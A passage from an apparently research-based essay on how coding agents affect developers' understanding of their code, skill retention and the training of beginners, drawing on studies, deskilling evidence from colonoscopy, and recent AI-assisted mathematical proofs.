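Students who used the agent could barely recognise their own code, given that guessing would score 50% on the second question. That may not matter much in itself, but many of them also didn't know what important pieces of the code were for. They predicted the effects of changes as well as the other group did, perhaps because those questions were too easy or because they still understood how the website behaved.

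All the students then added features to their own game using only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that better starting code raised the agent group's score by about 18 percentage points and weaker understanding lowered it by about 20, which would explain the similar results. They didn't vary understanding separately, so these estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups. Another limitation is that the agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model.

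Experienced developers don't always lose their understanding of a project. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) describes ten who used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar golf application with about 67,000 lines of code. Each worked for up to two and a quarter hours and then explained the work for a score out of 14. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero for understanding and admitted to not really looking at any files. Another developer scored 10, though the code passed only 31 tests.

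Of the other eight, four were above the middle of the group on both measures, and four were at or below it on both. The first four passed an average of 104.5 tests and had an average score of 10.8, although they spent only 1.5% of the session looking at source code. They spent about a quarter of it watching the agent work, and they often tried the application themselves. The four who did badly on both measures spent more time looking at code, mostly because of one person. A study of ten people can't show that watching an agent produces understanding, but these results suggest that time spent reading code is a poor measure of it.

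Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four professional engineers using an agent to write a script for Excel files in *I'm Not Reading All of That*. The engineers paid close attention to the plan, less attention while the agent worked, and very little to the finished code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain its first function. The researchers had supplied the task, so the engineers had little reason to care about the script beyond whether it worked.

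The results don't all agree. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood their tasks about equally well with and without AI, although those who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain it. Cognitive debt is supposed to take months to become serious, and none of these experiments followed people for that long.

### Asking an agent to explain the code

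Agents can read code much faster than people can, so perhaps people need to know only a project's structure and can ask an agent about the rest when it matters. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of its staff, 42% already used Claude every day to understand existing code. Some teams hand bugs back to agents and rely on tests to check that the repair hasn't broken older features. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) presents a tool that displays an agent-written project as a graph. In a study of 16 people, the tool shifted their understanding towards how the parts fit together.

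Herrengt accepts that people have never fully understood large systems, but says that somebody used to understand each part and could explain it, whereas now that person asks a model too. The objection is serious only if the model's explanation is worse than the person's would have been, or if nobody can tell whether it is right.

The main weakness of asking later is that someone has to know there is something to ask, which is possible for only some of the clinic's decisions.

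| Decision | Is it enough to ask an agent at the time? |
|---|---|
| How to respond when an owner gets two texts | Usually, because the complaint raises the question |
| Whether to offer online booking at a second branch | Usually, because the clinic can wait an hour for an answer |
| Whether to let couples register two numbers | Only if someone suspects that another feature assumes one |
| Whether to switch the system off during a Monday-morning failure | Perhaps not, because there may be no time to check the answer |
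| Which changes to accept without reading | Not by itself, because someone must know what they could damage |

Group A in Naur's example had the third kind of knowledge. Its members saw what was wrong with a proposal before anything broke. An agent could do some of this if the developer had it search for conflicting assumptions before every change. It would probably find that the displacement count uses telephone numbers, but it couldn't find an agreement that the vets never wrote down. People have less to remember when they write down more of the clinic's intentions.

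van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, discussed this with 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference. The group agreed that people can accept low-stakes decisions without fully understanding them. One participant did so when able to estimate that the possible damage was limited. But making that estimate takes some understanding of the system. A developer who thinks the two-number feature affects only a registration form will underestimate the damage it can do.

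A fast answer is also of limited use to someone who can't judge it. In the essay *Stack Underflow*, software engineer Malouf (2026) describes typing colleagues' questions into an agent during meetings so he can reply without a pause. He sometimes does this when he is out of his depth, which is when a wrong answer would be hardest to notice.

People therefore need to know more than the structure, but far less than every line of code. At the clinic, the developer should remember which rules must always hold, why the vets chose them, which parts of the system rely on them and which mistakes nobody can undo. An agent can look up most other things.

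### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles, posts and discussions, mostly by practitioners. These sources recommend recording the reasons for a design, keeping changes small enough to review, and making people show that they understand a change before it is accepted. Such sources are useful for finding out what teams try, but they rarely test whether it works.

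Writing selected parts by hand is the remedy with the best evidence. Oertel and colleagues compared it with using a chatbot, and students in Balepur's experiment who had to write or adapt code themselves understood the code better. It is also the slowest remedy, so it best suits small, important parts. The clinic's developer could write the allocation rule by hand and leave the booking page to an agent. One of van Heesch's participants already writes the first one or two features of a project by hand, but does so to show the agent what the code should look like.

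The evidence for small changes is weaker. Seven of Oertel's participants said they asked for less code at a time. Those who used less of the chatbot's code and copied less of the task description into their prompts also found faults faster. In Balepur's study, students who approved the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The first group had also scored higher on a knowledge test beforehand, so approving smaller pieces may not have caused the difference.

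Asking developers to explain a change before merging it is a sensible way to check that they understand it. The developer who passed 112 tests would have failed such a check immediately. Storey recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before release, but none of these studies tested whether the rule prevents later faults. The rule would also slow a team down and hardly be possible at the pace of OpenAI's Codex experiment. A team could require explanations only for the core, or ask people to rate their own understanding and follow up on low scores. In both Oertel's and Balepur's experiments, people who said they understood their code better tended to perform better. But Storey cites other research in which people who accepted AI answers uncritically became more confident even when the AI was wrong, so high ratings may be misleading.

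Decision records are short notes on what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. For the displacement rule, one might read:

> We count displacements by household, not by telephone number, because couples share animals and the vets want each family to be displaced only once. We rejected counting by animal because a family with three cats could then lose three appointments.

An agent that read this note before adding second telephone numbers would have a good chance of noticing the problem. Storey advises people to write such notes when they make the decision, because they may not be able to recover the reason later. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) proposes storing more than code with each commit, so that people can recover lost understanding when they need it. Herrengt's reviewer found that a complete transcript is a poor substitute for a short note.

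Written records are only a limited remedy. In Naur's compiler example, group B had extensive notes and still misunderstood the design. O'Brien (2026), in *Who is scientific code for?*, found scientists inventing private ways to mark which parts of agent-written code people should read and which are only for agents. These marks may help the scientist who made them, but colleagues who don't know the system can't use them.

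If nobody on a team understands the program any more, rebuilding it may be better than studying the old code. Naur thought a new team would often do better to discard a dead program and solve the problem again, at no greater cost. Agents make rewriting much cheaper, and Storey suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design. But rebuilding restores understanding only if people work through the design themselves.

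### Handing over the documentation

Documentation is one of the most popular tasks to delegate. Several people in van Heesch's group used AI to write decision records, which also give agents a memory that lasts between sessions. The group considered this use of AI largely uncontroversial but wanted people to supply the judgment behind each decision.

Documentation can keep much of its value to readers when an agent writes it. An agent can list every function, keep the list up to date and explain how to install the system, probably more reliably than a busy developer would. But the developer misses what they would have learned by writing it. To write a page about displaced appointments, the clinic's developer would have to say what counts as the same owner, and might realise that nobody had decided. An agent can describe whatever the code does, so it would write that the system counts by telephone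 number, as if someone had chosen that rule.

Generated documents can also hide cognitive debt. Storey warns that they make a team appear to understand the project when it doesn't. A page that gives a plausible but invented reason is worse than no page, because the next person or agent may treat that reason as a requirement. A new developer who finds no page at least knows that something is unknown.

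The clinic can avoid most of this by separating descriptions from reasons. An agent can still write the receptionists' guide, since a new receptionist can try it and report what doesn't work. For a decision record, the developer or a vet could dictate two sentences explaining why they chose the rule, and the agent could format them. If neither can explain the choice, they should settle the question before the agent writes anything.

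## Skill loss and the training of beginners

A developer who has lost track of one project can study it again if they can still read code, find faults and judge a design. When agents do the work that exercises these general skills, experienced people may lose them through disuse, and beginners may never acquire them for lack of practice.

Suppose the veterinary clinic's developer has ten years' experience of finding bugs and now leaves that work to an agent. We could check whether the developer is getting worse by comparing their unaided work before and after the change. A trainee who joins the clinic has no earlier skill to compare with, so we would need a similar trainee who learned without an agent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the records companies keep of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and rarely show whether anyone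 is forming new ones. The paper concludes that nobody is in a good position to tell whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automated plants partly because they considered people unreliable, but they could automate only the tasks they understood well enough. That left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

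Taking over is difficult and requires practice, which operators used to get by running the plant by hand every day. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills decline without use, that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the results. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore be out of practice when an alarm sounds. The next generation would be worse off, because the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand and their successors would not have.

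Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if manual control would be too risky.

Suppose the clinic's developer used to fix 20 bugs a month, one of them very hard, and an agent now fixes the other 19. The developer still has to fix the hard one, but without the practice the easier ones provided. If the agent improves until it fails to fix only one bug a year, the developer will face that bug with even less recent practice.

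A software developer can usually go back to yesterday's version and spend a day reading, while a chemical plant operator may have only minutes. Reviewing an agent's code is also better practice than watching a dial that hardly moves. Bainbridge's argument depends on the easy cases training people for the hard ones. If the hard bug comes from a misunderstanding about what the vets want, fixing 19 typing mistakes may have been poor preparation. The argument is strongest for urgent failures and for faults that only someone with practice would notice.

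### The paradox of supervision

Some of the engineers in Anthropic's 2025 interviews described a similar problem, which the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that engineers might lose by using it too much. One engineer worried less about becoming unable to work alone than about becoming unable to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a clever but dangerous solution, as a very talented junior engineer might, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

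Others missed what they used to learn by accident. Someone who tracks down a bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude often takes people directly to the problem. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it instantly, but now had to ask AI.

Several of their colleagues disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another was sure their skills were declining, but no longer needed those skills and expected to recover them if that changed. A third had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A fourth objected that people who talk of "getting rusty" assume programming will return to the way it was before AI.

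The fourth engineer is probably right that programming won't go back to how it was, but people may still need the old skills to check an agent's work. Relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it for the first time, so an expert's confidence may be justified if they notice the decline before it causes damage, but a beginner has no earlier skill to recover. One senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. They had learned that by programming the hard way, and thought a junior would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills, so we don't know which of these people judged themselves correctly.

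### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, done at Anthropic, of whether developers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants were new to Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once in the programming language Python, but they were not new to programming. They had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly. Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior", but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

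Each participant had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find faults in Trio code, read it and explain the ideas behind it. They knew there would be a quiz, but the researchers told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

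The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but they also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on the questions about finding faults, arguably the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. People without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

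The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some participants saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

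| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
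| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. This suggests people can use AI and still learn. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

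The trial measured knowledge minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last once the AI group used Trio again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because people can delegate to an agent with even less thought. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

The researchers also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A company that asks its trainees to practise without AI may have the same problem.

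### Evidence from later tests and from agents

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who did not. The AI group scored higher on programming tasks (89% against 69%) but lower on a test of what they remembered, both immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The students with AI hadn't simply needed longer to absorb what they had done, although two days is a short time in a career.

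*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes a larger trial in high-school mathematics, in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those students did 48% better in practice but then 17% worse in an exam without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that an AI tutor designed to guide students largely prevented the harm. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI but neither lost nor gained skill afterwards.

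Learners' intentions may also matter. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on handing mental work to an external aid. People who used the aid more performed better at the time but worse on a surprise memory test. This disadvantage almost disappeared among people who had to use the aid but knew that a test was coming. However, the task involved memory rather than programming, and Shen and Tamkin's participants learned less even though they knew about the quiz. Perhaps the instruction to work fast mattered more to them.

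In the closest experiment with agents, by Balepur and colleagues, students who built a web game with an agent understood it less well than those who used a limited chatbot. The researchers distinguish understanding one's own game from learning a general skill, which they didn't test. But their results show how an agent can hide a lack of skill. Among chatbot users, students who had done better on a web-programming test beforehand built better games, while among agent users, the weaker students' games were about as good as the stronger students'. In both groups, the weaker students understood their code less well. A manager who sees only the work a trainee produced with an agent could easily overestimate the trainee's skill.

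Many students recognised that the agent weakened their understanding but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. One asked why anyone should learn this if AI can do it. Trainees may therefore not choose the tools they would learn the most from.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

Doctors provide some of the best evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with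 those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, about a fifth less often. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate may have fallen because the doctors had begun to wait for the AI to point things out. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure this, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions another study in which people's eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI.

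The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but other differences could remain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and existing trends as other possible causes. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which strongly affects how much they find. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

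The study also detected no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination. But these are rare, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

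| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The group's average afterwards, 36.3%, was raised because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last period. When the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination, the apparent lasting benefit disappeared. The trial therefore didn't clearly show that the AI taught beginners anything or harmed them, though it could have missed a modest effect because some doctors did so few examinations.

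Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. It may also be that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a moderate lasting decline, but probably not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things.

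Together, these studies are weak evidence that experts who use AI every day become less careful when they work without it, and they give some reason to hope that the effect fades. Even a temporary decline would matter in software, because developers have to check the agents' work while they are relying on the agents.

### How senior and junior developers keep control

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten senior developers, with at least five years' full-time experience, and ten juniors, with at most one. They first asked five of the seniors for examples of knowledge that is hard to put into words, and turned the highest-rated example into a debugging task. The ten juniors then had 30 minutes to work on an administrative website using Cursor. The researchers had hidden the error messages, because real faults often give no warning. The other five seniors then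 reviewed the juniors' code and their instructions to the AI, without knowing whose they were.

On familiar work, both seniors and juniors kept control by giving the AI small, specific tasks and deciding which changes to accept. On unfamiliar work, seniors used the AI for ideas or low-level jobs and gave it detailed instructions, while juniors tended either to rely on it too much or to avoid it out of caution. When the AI made something up, juniors had little intuition to help them correct it. They also described feeling like impostors and getting little sense of accomplishment from their work.

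Company policies and default settings limited the ways people could choose to use AI. A junior whose employer expects everyone to use agents can't simply decide to learn by doing the work by hand, so the company partly determines whether its beginners learn.

The study is a useful description of how people work, but it can't be used to measure how much experience improves supervision, because only juniors did the debugging task, with no seniors for comparison. All 20 participants also came through LinkedIn and personal referrals. Still, the results fit Bainbridge's worry about successors, since the seniors directed the AI with instincts they had developed before it existed.

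### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm.

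That study compares occupations and doesn't identify which firms used AI. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) tried to identify them in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using data on 62 million workers in 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The relative decline came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

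AI is only one possible cause. American job advertisements for software developers began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive to invest in new products. Many technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and the easiest way to shrink is to stop recruiting beginners. The payroll study adjusts for shocks that hit everyone in a firm equally, but not for those that hit its youngest workers hardest. The firms that adopted AI in the other study may also have been ones that had overhired.

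The timing is also a reason for doubt. In early 2023, AI could suggest a few lines of code but do little of a junior developer's job by itself. Managers may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or for other reasons. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish surveys of AI use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or working hours, though averages for all workers could miss a change in the hiring of beginners.

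*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in occupations exposed to AI, but tentative signs that hiring of young people into those occupations had slowed. AI probably accounts for part of the decline in junior hiring, but these studies can't show how much. Most of their data predate late 2025, when agents became reliable enough for everyday use, so the effect of agents could be considerably larger. Feng and colleagues note that some employers are cutting junior roles as replaceable, while others are looking for young people who grew up with AI.

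### Why firms may not train the architects they need

Even if every firm wants experienced architects, each may prefer to let another firm train them. Suppose that over two years a beginner costs a firm $160,000 in pay and senior colleagues' time and does routine work worth $150,000, so training has a net cost of $10,000. The firm gains $40,000 over the following years from each trained developer who stays, but half leave for a competitor. The expected gain of $20,000 exceeds the net cost, so training is worthwhile.

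Now suppose an agent can do the same routine work for $30,000. The beginner's work then saves the firm only that much, so the net cost of training rises to $130,000. The firm would lose money even if every trainee stayed. But the training might still be worth $200,000, counting the developer's higher future pay and the gains to later employers and customers. Each firm acts sensibly by not training anyone, and after ten years architects are scarce for all of them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that agents can cause this problem without making architects any less useful. This is consistent with Gans's result that an expert job can outlast the junior job that supplied its routine work.

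The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that workers can pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. In the example, though, a beginner would have to give up at least $110,000 over two years, which few people could afford. Universities and governments could pay part of the cost. A firm also keeps some of the benefit when trainees learn things useful mainly to that firm, such as how its systems fit together.

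Agents may also reduce the time seniors spend training juniors. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but said the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If that is generally true, seniors would have fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't know to ask.

A firm might also refuse to train anyone because it expects agents to do the architects' work before a trainee is ready. If they did, the incentive problem would matter much less, but a firm that guessed wrong could not quickly make up for years without trainees.

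### The comparison with higher-level languages

Several of Anthropic's engineers did not think this loss of skill was new. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine and managed its memory by hand. Compilers later let them write in more readable languages by translating their code for the machine. Most programmers stopped learning to program at the machine level, and the profession grew. One engineer was glad to have learned to build linked lists, a basic way of storing data that modern languages handle automatically, but preferred to think about what the software lets people do.

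A skill isn't worth keeping just because it was once essential. Programmers may stop needing much of what agents now do for them, such as remembering the exact form of a command, just as many no longer need to manage memory by hand. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because anyone can quickly correct a syntax error by asking AI or searching the web.

The comparison with compilers fails where people still have to check the lower level. A compiler translates exact instructions by fixed rules, and when it has a fault, thousands of users may run into the same one, so programmers can nearly always trust it without reading its output. An agent starts from a description in ordinary English, fills in whatever is left open, and may make a mistake that appears in only one project. When the clinic's agent counted displaced appointments by telephone number, it made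 a decision that no compiler would have made. Somebody has to read the code or know which cases to test to catch such a decision.

Beginners also kept practising when programming moved to higher-level languages. Someone who learned Python instead of machine instructions still had to break a problem into exact steps, run the program and find out why it failed. With an agent, a beginner can skip all of this and still get a working program. One of the engineers noted that most programmers lost a deep understanding of computer memory in the earlier change. The profession managed because a small number of specialists kept that knowledge. It might rely on specialists in the same way for understanding code, but only if someone still trains them.

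The comparison will be more accurate if tests and other automatic checks become good enough for people to judge software entirely by what it does. The clinic's trainee should then spend more time learning how vets work and how to design a revealing test, and less time learning to read Python.

### Evidence for different ways of training

| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An AI tutor that guides learners | Largely prevented the harm from unrestricted AI in a trial with nearly 1,000 students, but in school mathematics |
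| Guided coding exercises with AI | Largest learning gains in a randomised trial with 54 people, run by the system's developers |
| Asking AI about concepts or for explanations | Associated with good quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but people chose the method themselves |
| Regular practice without AI | Bainbridge recommended it for plant operators and some Anthropic engineers do it, but neither tested it with agents |
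| Seniors review juniors' instructions to AI as well as their code | A proposal from Feng and colleagues |
| Agents that teach as they work | A proposal |

The 54-person trial in *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an ordinary AI assistant, an AI teacher, and a guided system in which learners wrote, ran and debugged code. Everyone then solved a new problem alone. The guided group differed from the others in several ways, so the trial can't show which feature helped. Each group also had fewer than 20 people.

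Learners who ask an agent for explanations don't always get better results. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, and those who pasted in the task description averaged 65%. Students who translated the requirements into technical terms did best, at 74%. These results suggest that learners benefit from working out part of the solution before they ask. They don't show that explanations are useless, because students may have asked for one when they were already lost.

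*Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing agents to teach some of what trainees used to pick up incidentally. Trainees in a hurry might ignore the lessons, just as they can ignore explanations now. Feng and colleagues propose that seniors review the instructions juniors give to agents. A senior can then see where a junior stopped thinking, which the finished code may not show. But the reviews take up seniors' time, and firms already have too little reason to spend that time on training.

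*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) recommends that courses teach specification explicitly and assess students differently, because finished code no longer distinguishes strong students from weak ones. Balepur's results support the change in assessment. Teaching specification makes sense if people will direct agents, but it can't replace practice in finding faults, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind.

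At the clinic, the trainee could write the first version of a small feature by hand, ask an agent to criticise it, and then explain to the developer which criticisms were right. For the next similar feature, the trainee could list the cases the code must handle, and the agent could then write it. Every month or so, the developer could plant a few faults in a copy of the system and see whether the trainee can find them without AI. The developer should probably take the same test.

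## Whether the novel part stays with people

Training future architects is worthwhile only if people will still be making the main decisions when the trainees are ready. People who expect this usually give one of three reasons: AI can't do the work well enough, someone has to be accountable for the result, or only the people concerned can say what they want. All three apply to the veterinary clinic's rule for allocating appointments, so they are easy to confuse, but different evidence would undermine each.

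### What would undermine each reason

| Reason for human control | Example at the clinic | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do it | An agent's allocation rule forgets owners who have already lost an appointment | Agents write rules as good as the developer's, without hints, on a fair sample of problems |
| Somebody must answer for it | An owner demands an explanation for a leaked medical record | Human approval catches no mistakes, or owners and courts accept that nobody at the clinic controlled the decision |
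| Only people can say what they want | The vets weigh a sick cat against an owner's three-week wait | The vets regularly prefer an agent's guess to what they had asked for |

What AI can do depends on the model and the task, and it may change within months. In the Ververs survey, two tasks had moved from human to shared work since 2025. People may also hand over work that they still do better than AI. In the chaining model, people who want to save time delegate a decision long before AI makes it as well as they do.

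Even with better agents, somebody must still answer for the result. But people can answer for a decision without making it, as the head of a hospital answers for operations they couldn't perform. People who answer for an agent's decisions need the power to refuse them and enough understanding to judge when they should. If a company's reviewers approved whatever passed the automatic tests, the company would still be liable, but the reviewers would add no protection beyond the tests.

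The clinic could test whether the vets need to state their wishes in advance. The vets would decide 30 new cases, and an agent would predict their decisions. Where the two differed, the developer would show the vets both answers without saying which was which. If the vets usually picked the agent's answer, asking them to write the rule would be a poor way to find out what they want. They would still be the judges, so their part would shrink from writing the rule to approving it.

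Novelty matters mainly because it affects whether an agent can do the work. The clinic may keep an ordinary decision about medical records because it has to answer for it, and may delegate an original one if an agent is good at it. Mathematics is a useful place to see whether agents can do original work, because a new proof requires new ideas and a computer can check whether they work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

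The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude.

Alpöge chose the problem. He had planned since his student days to work on it, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He also chose the approach. Two quite different ideas had worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the search towards a setting where they might work for the primes.

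They modeled their work on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which proves a counterpart of the hypothesis for another kind of number system. That argument relies on multiplicity, which roughly means that a function is zero several times over at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates one more degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge thinks this is the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

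By then, he says, he had little mastery of the branch of mathematics they had entered, and he released the proof before mastering the mathematics around it. So a person supplied the problem and the direction, and Claude supplied at least some of the ideas that made the proof work.

A computer did most of the checking. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check that Rubinstein ran with Claude Code at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's core checking program accepted every file, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community also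 verified the proof.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. Rubinstein therefore displays the five statements and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. A mathematician can read them in an afternoon, and doesn't have to read the 17 million lines to know that the result is true. The clinic's developer can't do the same, because no short statement captures everything the booking system should do.

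Understanding the proof, or having what Naur would call its theory, is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the hypothesis from an inequality it doesn't yet prove, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright.

Alpöge's description of who did what is first-hand, but Claude compiled the timeline of the discovery, and Alpöge warns that he is partly paraphrasing a summary of mathematics he doesn't know well. He also works for the company that sells Claude, though mathematicians don't usually give away credit for a result like this one. We can't tell from a single case whether Claude would have found the proof with a less expert guide.

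### The Cohen–Lenstra result

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. In larger number systems called quadratic fields, this can fail, and a structure called the class group measures how badly. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. For example, they predicted that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields (one of the two kinds) have, on average, exactly 2 elements *x* for which 5*x* = 0. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3*x* = 0 in 1971, but for 5 they couldn't even show that the average stayed below some limit.

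Google DeepMind published a proof in December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a system called Cogentic made the initial discovery and the later advances, guided by Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. Cogentic coordinates a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4.

Pagano understood enough of the argument to extract its central idea only after Cogentic had completed the proof, although "guidance" may suggest that Pagano supplied the ideas. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives this order of events in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), which describes the paper's own section on collaboration. Cogentic first lowered the best known bound dramatically, then showed that the average has a limit. The researchers pushed it to find the exact value, and it proved that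 the average is more than 1 and then that it equals 2.

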